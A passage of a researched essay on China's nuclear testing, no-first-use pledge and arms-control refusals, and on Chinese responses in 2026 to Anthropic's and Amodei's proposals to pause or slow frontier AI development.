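On 13 October, three days before the explosion, a group that included the editor of the *People's Daily* and a deputy foreign minister drafted the announcement at Zhou's direction. Mao and the other leaders received it the next day. They issued it in the name of the government, a form that Fravel says Beijing has used fairly rarely since 1949.

The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) repeats the charges of July 1963, including the one about the nuclear monopoly, almost word for word. It adds that in the year since the treaty, the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests and was still making weapons based on its earlier tests.

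Zhou had made the second point in private the previous September, when he told visiting Kenyan nationalists that the three powers no longer needed atmospheric tests because they already had the main data. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation* (1963), he added that Washington could give France this data, while Moscow had restricted itself. He was right about the data, but the treaty actually puts the same restrictions on both superpowers' help to their allies.

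The Chinese government directed almost all its anger at the United States. It named the Soviet Union only as a signatory of the treaty, though it also promised that China would commit "neither the error of adventurism nor the error of capitulationism", the two faults Beijing had found in Khrushchev's handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev's colleagues had removed him from office two days before the test, so Beijing had some reason to wait and see what his successors would do.

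#### Why China said it had no choice

The Chinese government wrote that China was "forced" to test and develop nuclear weapons. Beijing's 1965 translation, in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *China Gets the Bomb, 1964*, uses "under compulsion". The government argued that every state may defend itself, that the United States was threatening China with nuclear weapons, and that Washington had blocked the complete prohibition that would have made a Chinese bomb unnecessary.

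Most of the threats the Chinese government listed were too recent to have forced it to build the bomb. It mentioned nuclear submarines in Japan, missile submarines in the Taiwan Strait and the plan for a joint NATO nuclear force, but Mao had ordered the bomb in January 1955. *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security* (Niu, 2025) cites two earlier threats that are better evidence: President Truman's remark in November 1950 that he was considering using the bomb in Korea, and the Eisenhower administration's nuclear threat in May 1953. China had a real grievance, but "forced" is too strong. Other countries that faced a nuclear-armed enemy did not build a bomb, though most of them had an ally they trusted more than China trusted the Soviet Union.

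The government also claimed that a Chinese bomb would help to abolish nuclear weapons. It wrote of the nuclear powers, "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty". It argued that once their opponents had the bomb too, nuclear threats would lose their force and complete prohibition would become more likely. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea all built arsenals in the following decades, without bringing abolition closer.

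#### The call for a summit

The Chinese government repeated its 1963 proposal for a world summit on destroying all nuclear weapons, but the summit never took place. The new plan dropped the earlier list of preliminary measures, such as closing foreign bases. It asked only that, as a first step, the nuclear powers and countries that might soon join them promise not to use the weapons against each other or anyone else. It also dropped the demand for an immediate end to all tests, and China now planned to continue its own.

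On 3 November Zhou explained China's reasons for building the bomb to a visiting British minister, Douglas Jay, and told him the three-power treaty did not go far enough, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Zhou Enlai's Discussion with British Minister* (1964).

### The no-first-use pledge

The most lasting part of the statement was a promise that China would "never at any time and under any circumstances" be the first to use nuclear weapons. No other nuclear power had made such a promise. China gave up very little by making it in October 1964, when it had exploded a single device on a tower and had no way to deliver another.

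China's no-first-use pledge later shaped its arsenal, because a country that will not strike first needs weapons that can survive an enemy's first strike. Fravel uses this to explain why China put missiles first in tunnels and silos and then on trucks and submarines. A 1996 manual for the missile force mentions no first use eighteen times.

Niu, of Tsinghua University, argues that China has kept its pledge. He says that it has never made nuclear threats in a conflict, and that it proposed a no-first-use treaty to the other nuclear powers in 1994. Tong Zhao is more sceptical in *The Bomb is Back* (2026), writing that the Chinese military is moving towards launching its missiles once it detects an incoming attack, before any warhead lands. In 2019 the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department said publicly that this would be incompatible with the pledge, apparently unaware that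 the military was working on it. Zhao adds that authoritative military documents discuss the option of threatening nuclear use to deter conventional strikes on strategic targets.

Launching on warning doesn't break the pledge if the warning is correct, but if it is a false alarm, China would have used nuclear weapons first without meaning to. Niu reports that Chinese experts consider the posture less likely now that a larger arsenal could better survive an attack. This is logical, but it is a prediction, and Zhao's account of what the military is building suggests the opposite.

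### Foreign reactions

President Johnson condemned the test as reflecting policies that did not serve peace. He also played down its military importance and offered countries without the bomb support against nuclear blackmail, much as Robert Johnson's State Department study had recommended. American aircraft collected debris from the cloud, and chemists found that the bomb had used uranium, not the plutonium analysts had expected. The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb* reports that Chiang Kai-shek called for an attack on the Chinese sites, as Taiwan's leaders had in April. Washington again refused the request.

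The new Soviet leaders said little about the test in public. They hoped for better relations with Beijing, and criticizing it in their first week in power would not have helped. Within months the two governments were quarrelling again.

Opinion among the poorer countries was divided. At the second summit of non-aligned states, which ended in Cairo six days before the test, the Indian prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, had suggested sending a mission to Beijing to persuade China not to build a bomb. India condemned the explosion. Japan, which was hosting the Olympic Games that week, expressed "deep regret" and worried about fallout.

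Pakistan's foreign ministry called China's bomb "the pride and glory of all Asians", and Indonesian and Ghanaian officials praised it in similar terms. All three countries had signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Moscow had described the 1963 signatures as a worldwide referendum against China, but signing the treaty evidently did not stop a government from welcoming China's test.

### The refusal of 1966

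In June 1966 the *People's Daily* announced that China would not join the treaty "under any circumstance" or attend any disarmament conference. According to The Press' *Limited Test Ban* (1966), the newspaper disclosed that an American ambassador had asked whether China would consider a mutual no-first-use agreement in connection with the treaty. The newspaper called this "a fraud" to lure China into signing.

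If this account is accurate, Washington was willing to discuss a bilateral version of the first step that Beijing had proposed in 1964, in return for an end to Chinese atmospheric tests. Beijing had some grounds for suspicion, because it would have had to accept an immediate and easily checked halt to those tests in exchange for a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which nobody can verify. But China had been asking for such a pledge for almost two years, and it was four months from its missile test and a year from its hydrogen bomb. Its leaders most likely valued the tests more than the pledge.

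### Testing in the open air and underground

China conducted 45 nuclear tests by the usual count, all at Lop Nur, the last in 1996. Hui Zhang counts 46. Twenty-three were atmospheric, including a failure in 1979 when the bomb's parachute did not open and the bomb crashed without a nuclear explosion. The United States conducted more than a thousand tests.

China tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 16 October 1980, sixteen years to the day after its first test. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped atmospheric testing in 1963, and France in 1974. No country is known to have tested in the atmosphere since 1980. China's atmospheric tests had a combined yield of more than 22 megatons, about a thousand times that of its first bomb.

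China's tests exposed people in Xinjiang to fallout for sixteen years, and the harm is disputed. Jun Takada, a Japanese professor, argued in 2009 that the fallout had probably killed at least 190,000 people. Tong Zhao thinks this estimate needs a large downward revision. It assumed that the biggest bombs exploded on the ground, where a fireball draws up soil and causes heavy local fallout, but according to Hui Zhang's research, nearly all the megaton explosions occurred at about 3,000 metres or higher. Zhao also cites official Chinese statistics, uncovered by foreign journalists, that show markedly higher cancer rates around test sites than elsewhere. He blames official secrecy for the uncertainty. Soldiers at Lop Nur were never told about the dangers of radiation.

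In March 1986 the Chinese premier, Zhao Ziyang, promised that China would hold no more atmospheric tests. China still did not join the treaty, but in practice it accepted its main rule, 23 years after it was signed. By then China had tested nine times underground and had not exploded a bomb in the air for more than five years. Zhou had complained to the Kenyans that the three powers were giving up tests they no longer needed, and the same complaint now applied to China.

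China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also bans underground tests, in 1996 but has not ratified it. In February 2026 the American government accused China of secret nuclear tests (Isachenkov and Keaten, 2026, *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests*). Beijing called the charge "outright lies". The public evidence is thin. *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (Ashtakala, 2026) reports that the international monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events on 22 June 2020, too weak for its experts to determine the cause. Ashtakala adds that China restricts data from monitoring stations on its territory, which makes its denials harder to check.

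### Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China's view of the nuclear monopoly changed once it was part of it. In March 1992 it acceded to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which it had long denounced as discriminatory. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and every other member promises never to acquire the bomb. China qualified because it had first tested a bomb about two years before that date. By joining, it accepted a legal division between five nuclear powers and everyone else, and asked other countries to make a promise that it had told Moscow in 1962 it would never tolerate. Also in 1962, Hilsman had imagined that China might sign a treaty after it got the bomb. Beijing can reply that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unlike the 1963 one, obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.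 That difference is real, but China has been no keener than the other nuclear powers to act on the obligation. When most of the world's non-nuclear states negotiated a complete prohibition of nuclear weapons in 2017, China did not take part.

### The refusal of arms talks in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Washington wanted any successor to include China. Two days before the expiry, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called this "neither fair nor reasonable" because the three countries' capabilities were "completely on different scales" (Zhang, 2026, *China calls arms control talks with US, Russia 'neither fair nor reasonable'*). On the day of the expiry, the ministry repeated that China would not join nuclear talks "at this stage" (Ahram Online, 2026, *China says it will not join nuclear talks 'at this stage'*).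 The United States then proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability (Arms Control Association, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

Beijing gave the same answer in October, when another spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said the United States had a "special and primary responsibility" to disarm. UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* reports her remarks alongside estimates of about 620 Chinese warheads, 5,042 American and 5,420 Russian, though the American and Russian totals include retired warheads. The usable American and Russian stockpiles together hold about 8,100 warheads, according to figures in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), or thirteen times the Chinese total. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as the United States or Russia has in its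 usable stockpile now.

On 19 November Xi Jinping received Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, the first time the three countries' leaders had met together. Xi told them that nuclear weapons should be completely prohibited and destroyed, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). China had called for the same thing in 1963 and 1964. Xi also urged them to uphold the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. The three leaders agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but set no date and announced no talks on reducing arsenals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

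#### How critics and defenders read the refusal

Critics think China is deliberately delaying arms control talks. Hindustan Times' *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up* predicts that China will not negotiate until it reaches parity, with about 1,780 weapons ready for use, around 2035. The article calls China's no-first-use policy "probably now no more than a figleaf" and argues that China wants a force strong enough to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. Ashtakala accuses Beijing of borrowing the language of the non-aligned countries to avoid scrutiny. She thinks China's argument that its arsenal is comparatively small gets weaker as that arsenal approaches 1,000 warheads, especially since Beijing avoids even preliminary talks.

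Chinese officials answer that their country keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires and "never engages in arms race with anyone", as one told TASS. That is hard to reconcile with an arsenal that SIPRI says is growing faster than any other. Niu makes a better case, arguing that American missile defences and better American means of finding Chinese missiles and submarines threaten China's ability to retaliate, so the old minimum may no longer be enough. To explain why Beijing dislikes talks about managing risks, he says some Chinese experts compare them to giving the United States a seat belt, which would let it drive more recklessly near China. He also acknowledges that Chinese scholars debated whether to show restraint in the early 2000s, but that by about 2020 only the case for more weapons could be heard.

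The strength of the argument from size depends on what the other states propose. A freeze at current numbers would lock in China's inferiority, much as the 1963 treaty would have done, but an equal ceiling would not. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China is unlikely to exceed New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loads every launcher it has. The size of a state's arsenal also has no bearing on whether it should warn others before a missile test. China has an agreement with Russia to give such warnings and voluntarily notified the United States of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, but it has resisted new commitments of this kind.

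By saying "at this stage", Beijing implies that China will negotiate eventually, but doesn't specify the number of warheads at which talks would become fair. In 1963 China objected that a ban would keep it from getting a bomb. Now that it has several hundred warheads, enough to destroy any country's major cities, it objects that other countries have more.

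## Chinese replies to the AI pause and slowdown proposals of 2026

In 2026 the American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, twice proposed ways of slowing frontier AI. Unlike the treaty Beijing rejected in 1963, which three governments had already agreed to, these proposals came from a private company whose own government opposed slowing down. President Trump called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

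### An option to pause

Anthropic published the first proposal, a report titled "When AI Builds Itself", on 4 June. The company warned that within two years AI systems might design, train and improve their own successors with less and less human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. As evidence, it reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from less than 10 per cent in early 2025. It also cited a finding by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, that the length of tasks frontier models can complete with a 50 per cent success rate doubles about every four months.

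Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier models, so that society and alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) could keep up. It was asking for the means to pause, which is weaker than calling for a pause now. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had told the BBC that the industry has a gas pedal but no brake.

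The company argued that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one, because its competitors would carry on. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. In practice, both American and Chinese companies would have to take part.

Five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai replied on 17 June in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They wrote as academics, not officials. They treated the report as a call for a pause, although they quoted the sentence about an "option" near the end.

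#### The argument from the share offering

The Fudan researchers suspect that Anthropic had a commercial motive for its report. The company raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, filed confidentially on 1 June for a share offering, and published the report on 4 June. The researchers argue that a reputation for safety sets Anthropic apart from its competitors, so strengthening that reputation just before a listing makes business sense. They add that the figures Anthropic offers as signs of danger also show investors how capable its models are. On 9 June, the company released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

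The dates are only weak evidence for the suspicion they raise. The researchers themselves trace Anthropic's public warnings to at least August 2025, and in early May Clark had put the chance of self-improving AI by the end of 2028 at about 60 per cent. Investors might also be wary of a company that wants a way to halt its own industry.

The researchers make a better point about a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign it. The pause would have left OpenAI, the competitor that made GPT-4, in the lead. Self-interest could explain Amodei's change of mind, but he may also have become more worried as the models improved.

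Much of the scepticism in the Fudan analysis comes from American sources. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competitive landscape to protect its own position. His question resembles Beijing's 1963 complaint about the nuclear monopoly, though he was talking about companies.

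#### Verification and military work

The rest of the Fudan analysis depends less on Anthropic's motives. Inspectors can visit the silos and large plants that nuclear weapons need, but a company can train a model inside a private data centre, and outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on classified networks, which moves more of the work out of sight. Models also change within weeks or months, so several generations could pass while diplomats negotiate. Anthropic had conceded that a pause would be harder to verify than nuclear arms control, though it cited the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles as an encouraging precedent.

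The researchers also claim that a pause would not cover thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups. This is less convincing, because Anthropic's proposal concerned well-resourced laboratories, and few start-ups can afford to train frontier models.

Anyone in Beijing who considered the pause would have had to trust Anthropic, and the company's work for the American government gives a Chinese reader the strongest reason not to. In 2025 Claude became the first frontier model approved for the government's classified networks. Anthropic forbids two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans, but the surveillance limit does not protect anyone in China. On 5 June, the day after the pause report, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use the Mythos model and design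 offensive cyber operations.

The researchers are less fair about Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. In early 2026 the company refused to drop its two limits, and the defence secretary then labelled it a supply chain risk. The company said the label would cost it billions of dollars in revenue. The researchers treat the dispute as part of a "safety narrative", but branding seems an unlikely motive for a refusal that put so much revenue at risk.

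The researchers end with an event that suited their argument. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The researchers joke that Trump and his commerce secretary had perhaps read the pause proposal closely.

The Chinese government does not seem to have answered the June report directly. On 5 June the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI should not become a field of confrontation among major powers, but she was replying to a question about Western talk of a race between China and the United States (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*, *China Daily*).

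### Amodei's essay of September

Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", saying he now wanted the industry to slow down. He predicted that if it didn't, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would get permanent access to the laboratories, much like that of employees. OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가* reports that Anthropic promised to do this on its own. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian report based on Bloomberg, lists the next steps as regulatory standards in democratic countries and, eventually, global coordination. Amodei wrote that pacing AI globally would "require cooperation with China".

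The essay also contained demands directed at China:

- The United States should not sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them. It should also stop smuggling and Chinese use of foreign data centres by remote access.
- It should crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.
- AI companies should improve their security so that nobody can steal their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

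These demands are part of how the plan works. Amodei argued that the United States can slow down only by as much as its lead over China. If American models were nine months ahead, American companies could delay by nine months, but any longer would put projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party in front. A wider lead therefore allows a longer slowdown. Amodei believed his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Global Times quoted this passage in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*.

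Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, quickly supported Amodei. OhmyNews points out that they endorsed a slower pace but did not publicly endorse the measures against China.

### Who replied

Chinese figures of very different standing commented in the days around the essay's publication. News reports link some of these remarks to the essay, although they were about something else.

| Date | Speaker | Standing | Subject |
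|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Commerce ministry | Official | American accusations of distillation |
| 12 or 13 September | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Official, in an article of his own | AI and national security |
| 13 September | *Global Times* commentary | State media | Amodei's essay |
| 13 September | Xiang Ligang, Liu Shaoshan, Xiao Qian | Individual views, in the *Global Times* | Amodei's essay |
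| 14 and 15 September | Foreign ministry | Official | The calls for a slowdown |
| 16 September | Ma Jihua, Li Yong, Zhou Mi | Individual views, in the *Global Times* | The American debate about slowing down |

China's foreign ministry answered Amodei, and the official news agency, Xinhua, published its reply in *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). News reports disagree about which ministry replied. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, mistakenly writes that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that Washington was pursuing technological hegemony. The *Global Times* article that Stan cites dates the remark to several days before the essay. According to the translation in the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026),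 the ministry made the statement on 9 September in response to three American security agencies that had accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation.

#### The two ministries

At a briefing on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good global governance of AI. He called on all parties to promote AI's "open and inclusive development". The next day the ministry added that countries or companies acting alone could hardly produce an effective solution, and that AI needed true multilateralism, according to *中国回应AI"放缓论"倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

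Vesti.bg describes this as a rejection of the calls to slow down, but Guo objected to the portrayal of China as a threat and took no position on the pace of development. OhmyNews interprets China as asking why an American company should set the limit on how fast AI is developed. This interpretation fits the ministry's second reply better than its first, which was mostly a complaint about tone.

The commerce ministry did accuse the United States of "seeking to monopolize computing power" and suppressing competition, but in a statement on a different subject, distillation. It called distillation a normal practice and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to pressure Chinese companies. It also said China was ready for constructive talks on AI. The ministry had already said on 27 July that distillation was widespread in both countries, after Americans accused the Chinese company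 Moonshot AI of using it to build its Kimi K3 model, according to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

So the official Chinese complaint most like that of 1963 was about access to chips and models, and Beijing made it before Amodei proposed a slowdown.

#### State media and individual experts

The *Global Times*, which belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, was much harsher than the foreign ministry. One of its commentaries called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and accused him of wanting to choke off China first, widen the gap and only then negotiate a slowdown. This is a hostile but recognisable account of his position, since he did make the length of a slowdown depend on the size of the American lead.

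The newspaper had less basis for claiming that he wanted to exclude China from global governance, because he had written that a global slowdown needed Chinese cooperation. It accepted that runaway technology is a real danger to everyone. It also claimed that cutting China off would make a loss of control more likely, but did not explain how.

Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, written for the *Global Times*, quotes two commentators who suspect self-interest behind the calls for a slowdown. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, said that when a leader finds it harder to stay ahead, "you want everyone else to slow down". He predicted that no company would really do so, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies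 whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Neither mentions nuclear weapons in the remarks Qi quotes.

Ma had some reason for his prediction, since the only step Anthropic had promised to take alone was to admit outside evaluators, which does not in itself slow AI development. The wider thesis of Qi's article, reported as the experts' view, is that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. This is harder to test, because if both choices count as containment, it is hard to see what would not. Still, Amodei and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives and an opponent of any moratorium, had both invoked competition with China.

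The three experts in the earlier *Global Times* article were more specific. Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that when the public believes AI will decide the future of nations, AI companies become "strategic infrastructure" and their valuations rise. He also said people should take the long-term risks seriously. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed to competition from Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download. In her view, Amodei wanted to keep Chinese companies away from American models to protect his own company's advantage. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on technology policy, thought it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back.

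#### Chen Yixin's article

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, so his views carry more official weight than a newspaper commentary. In an article published by the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, he called AI a new arena of great-power rivalry and asked for a "security barrier" around it, according to 14ymedio's *China acusa a EE UU de librar una "guerra fría*. He wanted closer supervision of data, algorithms and computing infrastructure. He also accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, which The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) takes to mean the United States.

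Chen was probably not answering Amodei. The Korea Times dates his article to Saturday, the day Amodei's essay appeared, while WYSO and 14ymedio date it to Sunday. Even if it appeared on Sunday, a minister would have had to write and publish a policy article within about a day. The article is better evidence of what Chinese security officials already thought. Chen regarded AI as dangerous and believed that the United States was using its lead against other countries.

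### The official line on AI risk

The Chinese government had combined these two ideas for years. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a year after Washington imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips. The initiative calls for AI to remain under human control. It also opposes exclusive groups formed to obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of "technological monopolies" and unilateral coercion to disrupt the supply chain. Beijing's complaint about monopoly therefore predates Anthropic's proposals, just as its secret memoranda of 1962 predate the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

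On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech titled "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). Stanford University's DigiChina *Forum* describes the conference as a crucial venue for Beijing to present an alternative model of AI development. In November Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

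None of these statements includes a call to slow down. China's public position is compatible with wanting human control over AI while also wanting Chinese companies to build more capable systems as quickly as possible. Vesti.bg notes that Beijing regulates AI strictly at home but is not inclined to accept limits from abroad. Zhu Feida, a computer scientist in Singapore, told Lianhe Zaobao that China takes model safety seriously but objects when outsiders treat its AI development as a threat.

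### Whether export controls and safety are separate aims

An American official could answer the Chinese complaint by saying that export controls and safety agreements have separate aims. Chip controls limit the computing power available to a military rival, while a safety agreement concerns how companies test and release their models. The two policies can exist together, as they did when the United States kept military technology from the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War while negotiating arms control with it.

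The Trump administration acts as if it accepts this argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has promoted AI talks with China, said in November that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips there. The administration does license some sales, such as those of Nvidia's H200 processors.

Amodei's essay makes the argument harder to use, because his plan relies on the controls to make a slowdown feasible. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, gave the most careful Chinese reply. He told Lianhe Zaobao that Amodei's measures could have legitimate grounds in security or intellectual property, but that they easily turn into competition policy if each one comes to be judged by whether it delays Chinese progress.

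The demands differ in how well they meet that test. Protecting model weights from theft makes sense whatever happens in China, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards. Restrictions on distillation can protect intellectual property, although they also slow down followers. A ban on chip sales is the hardest to justify as a safety measure in Sun's sense, since Amodei himself recommends the package as a way to hold China back. The Chinese objection to his proposal is therefore largely right about chips. A government may have good military reasons to stay ahead of a rival, and these could justify the controls, but that is a different argument from safety.

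Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told WYSO that each country wants to prevent the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. From Beijing's point of view, she said, it is unclear what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. China would be accepting limits on its best models while those restrictions kept it behind.

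Cai Cuihong, also of the Fudan centre, suggests cooperating where neither country has to reveal its most sensitive technology. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), she proposes keeping humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons, agreeing on ways to test models for dangerous abilities, and notifying each other of serious incidents. Sun likewise wants to begin with limited, verifiable risks that both governments want to avoid. These proposals would leave the chip controls in place and not slow anyone's AI development.

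### The dialogue with Washington

The two governments have so far followed this narrower course. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xi and Trump agreed to government talks about AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. On 30 August a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster set out terms for the talks. It wrote that before any "substantive" talks, Washington had to prove that American companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also called for the participants to jointly distinguish real security threats from "mere technological competition". Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that the account often signals official thinking, but its terms were not a formal government position.

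American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after Xi visited Trump later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The plan included a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

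On 28 September a foreign reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the two-country arrangement China had agreed to was closer to the American approach, which concentrates on safety and warnings, than to China's broader multilateral one. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, but that China was also willing to talk to Washington directly (Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*). He avoided the comparison, but the question was reasonable, because China had agreed to the arrangement less than two weeks after insisting on true multilateralism in its reply to Amodei.

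In November Bessent told an audience at the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue was under way. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other quickly of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, so what is known of its terms comes from Bessent's account. It would be broader than Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

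By early December the dialogue had produced little that outsiders could check. Bessent had said in November that the warning channel was still being built. There was no public sign of shared testing methods, and no public confirmation that the formal session promised by November had taken place. The agenda Bessent described covered incidents, testing and human control, but not the pace of frontier development, which was the subject of both of Anthropic's proposals.

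## How Chinese scholars use nuclear history in writing about AI

No named Chinese author appears to have compared the proposals to slow AI with the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Chinese writing on AI is vast, so someone may have made the comparison in a column or blog post, but the better-known replies to Anthropic and Amodei do not. Chinese scholars often write about AI and nuclear weapons together, but mostly to ask whether nuclear arms control is a good model for governing AI, or whether American military AI could help destroy China's missiles.

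### The treaty as a success

*Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 issue of the English-language newsletter Geopolitechs, mentions the treaty. Its author, who takes part in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts, argues that shocks have done more than years of debate to make governments control new technologies. The author says the Cuban missile crisis and the large nuclear tests of the 1950s led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Chernobyl disaster led to rules on reporting nuclear accidents. The author thinks Anthropic's Mythos model may have a similar effect, because it reportedly finds weaknesses in software and can quickly turn them into working attacks.

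The nuclear part of this history is roughly right, though the author doesn't mention that China refused the 1963 treaty. Another example is weaker, because the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 could hardly have given the European Union momentum for a data protection law it adopted in 2016.

Later in the newsletter, the author reports a complaint much closer to Beijing's in 1963. Some unnamed Chinese observers think Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails to constrain others when the American lead is small, and relies on pressure when the lead is overwhelming. They think the United States often tries to keep others from getting a strategic technology it already has, or to "at least slow others down as much as possible". The author does not connect this complaint with the treaty, but the observers could have cited it, since in 1963 Washington negotiated with Moscow and asked its generals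 for a plan to bomb China's nuclear plants.

Ma Jihua and the Fudan researchers also made arguments about timing in their replies to Amodei and Anthropic. But people make similar arguments about patents and trade rules, so the argument alone is not evidence that a writer is thinking of the 1963 treaty.

### Su and Jia's case against the nuclear analogy

The most thorough Chinese discussion of the analogy argues against it. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy") in a Peking University journal. They were responding mostly to foreign proposals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted to control AI development much as governments control nuclear technology. Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison had recommended nuclear arms control as a guide to preventing an AI arms race, and in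 July 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Su and Jia accept that the comparison has some basis. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, both could cause disasters, and both advanced quickly while two great powers were competing. Many international relations scholars also believe that countries rise by mastering the leading technology of their age before others do, which would give AI the role the bomb once had. Su and Jia reply that how widely a technology spreads matters just as much. They point out that electricity took about 50 years to raise productivity.

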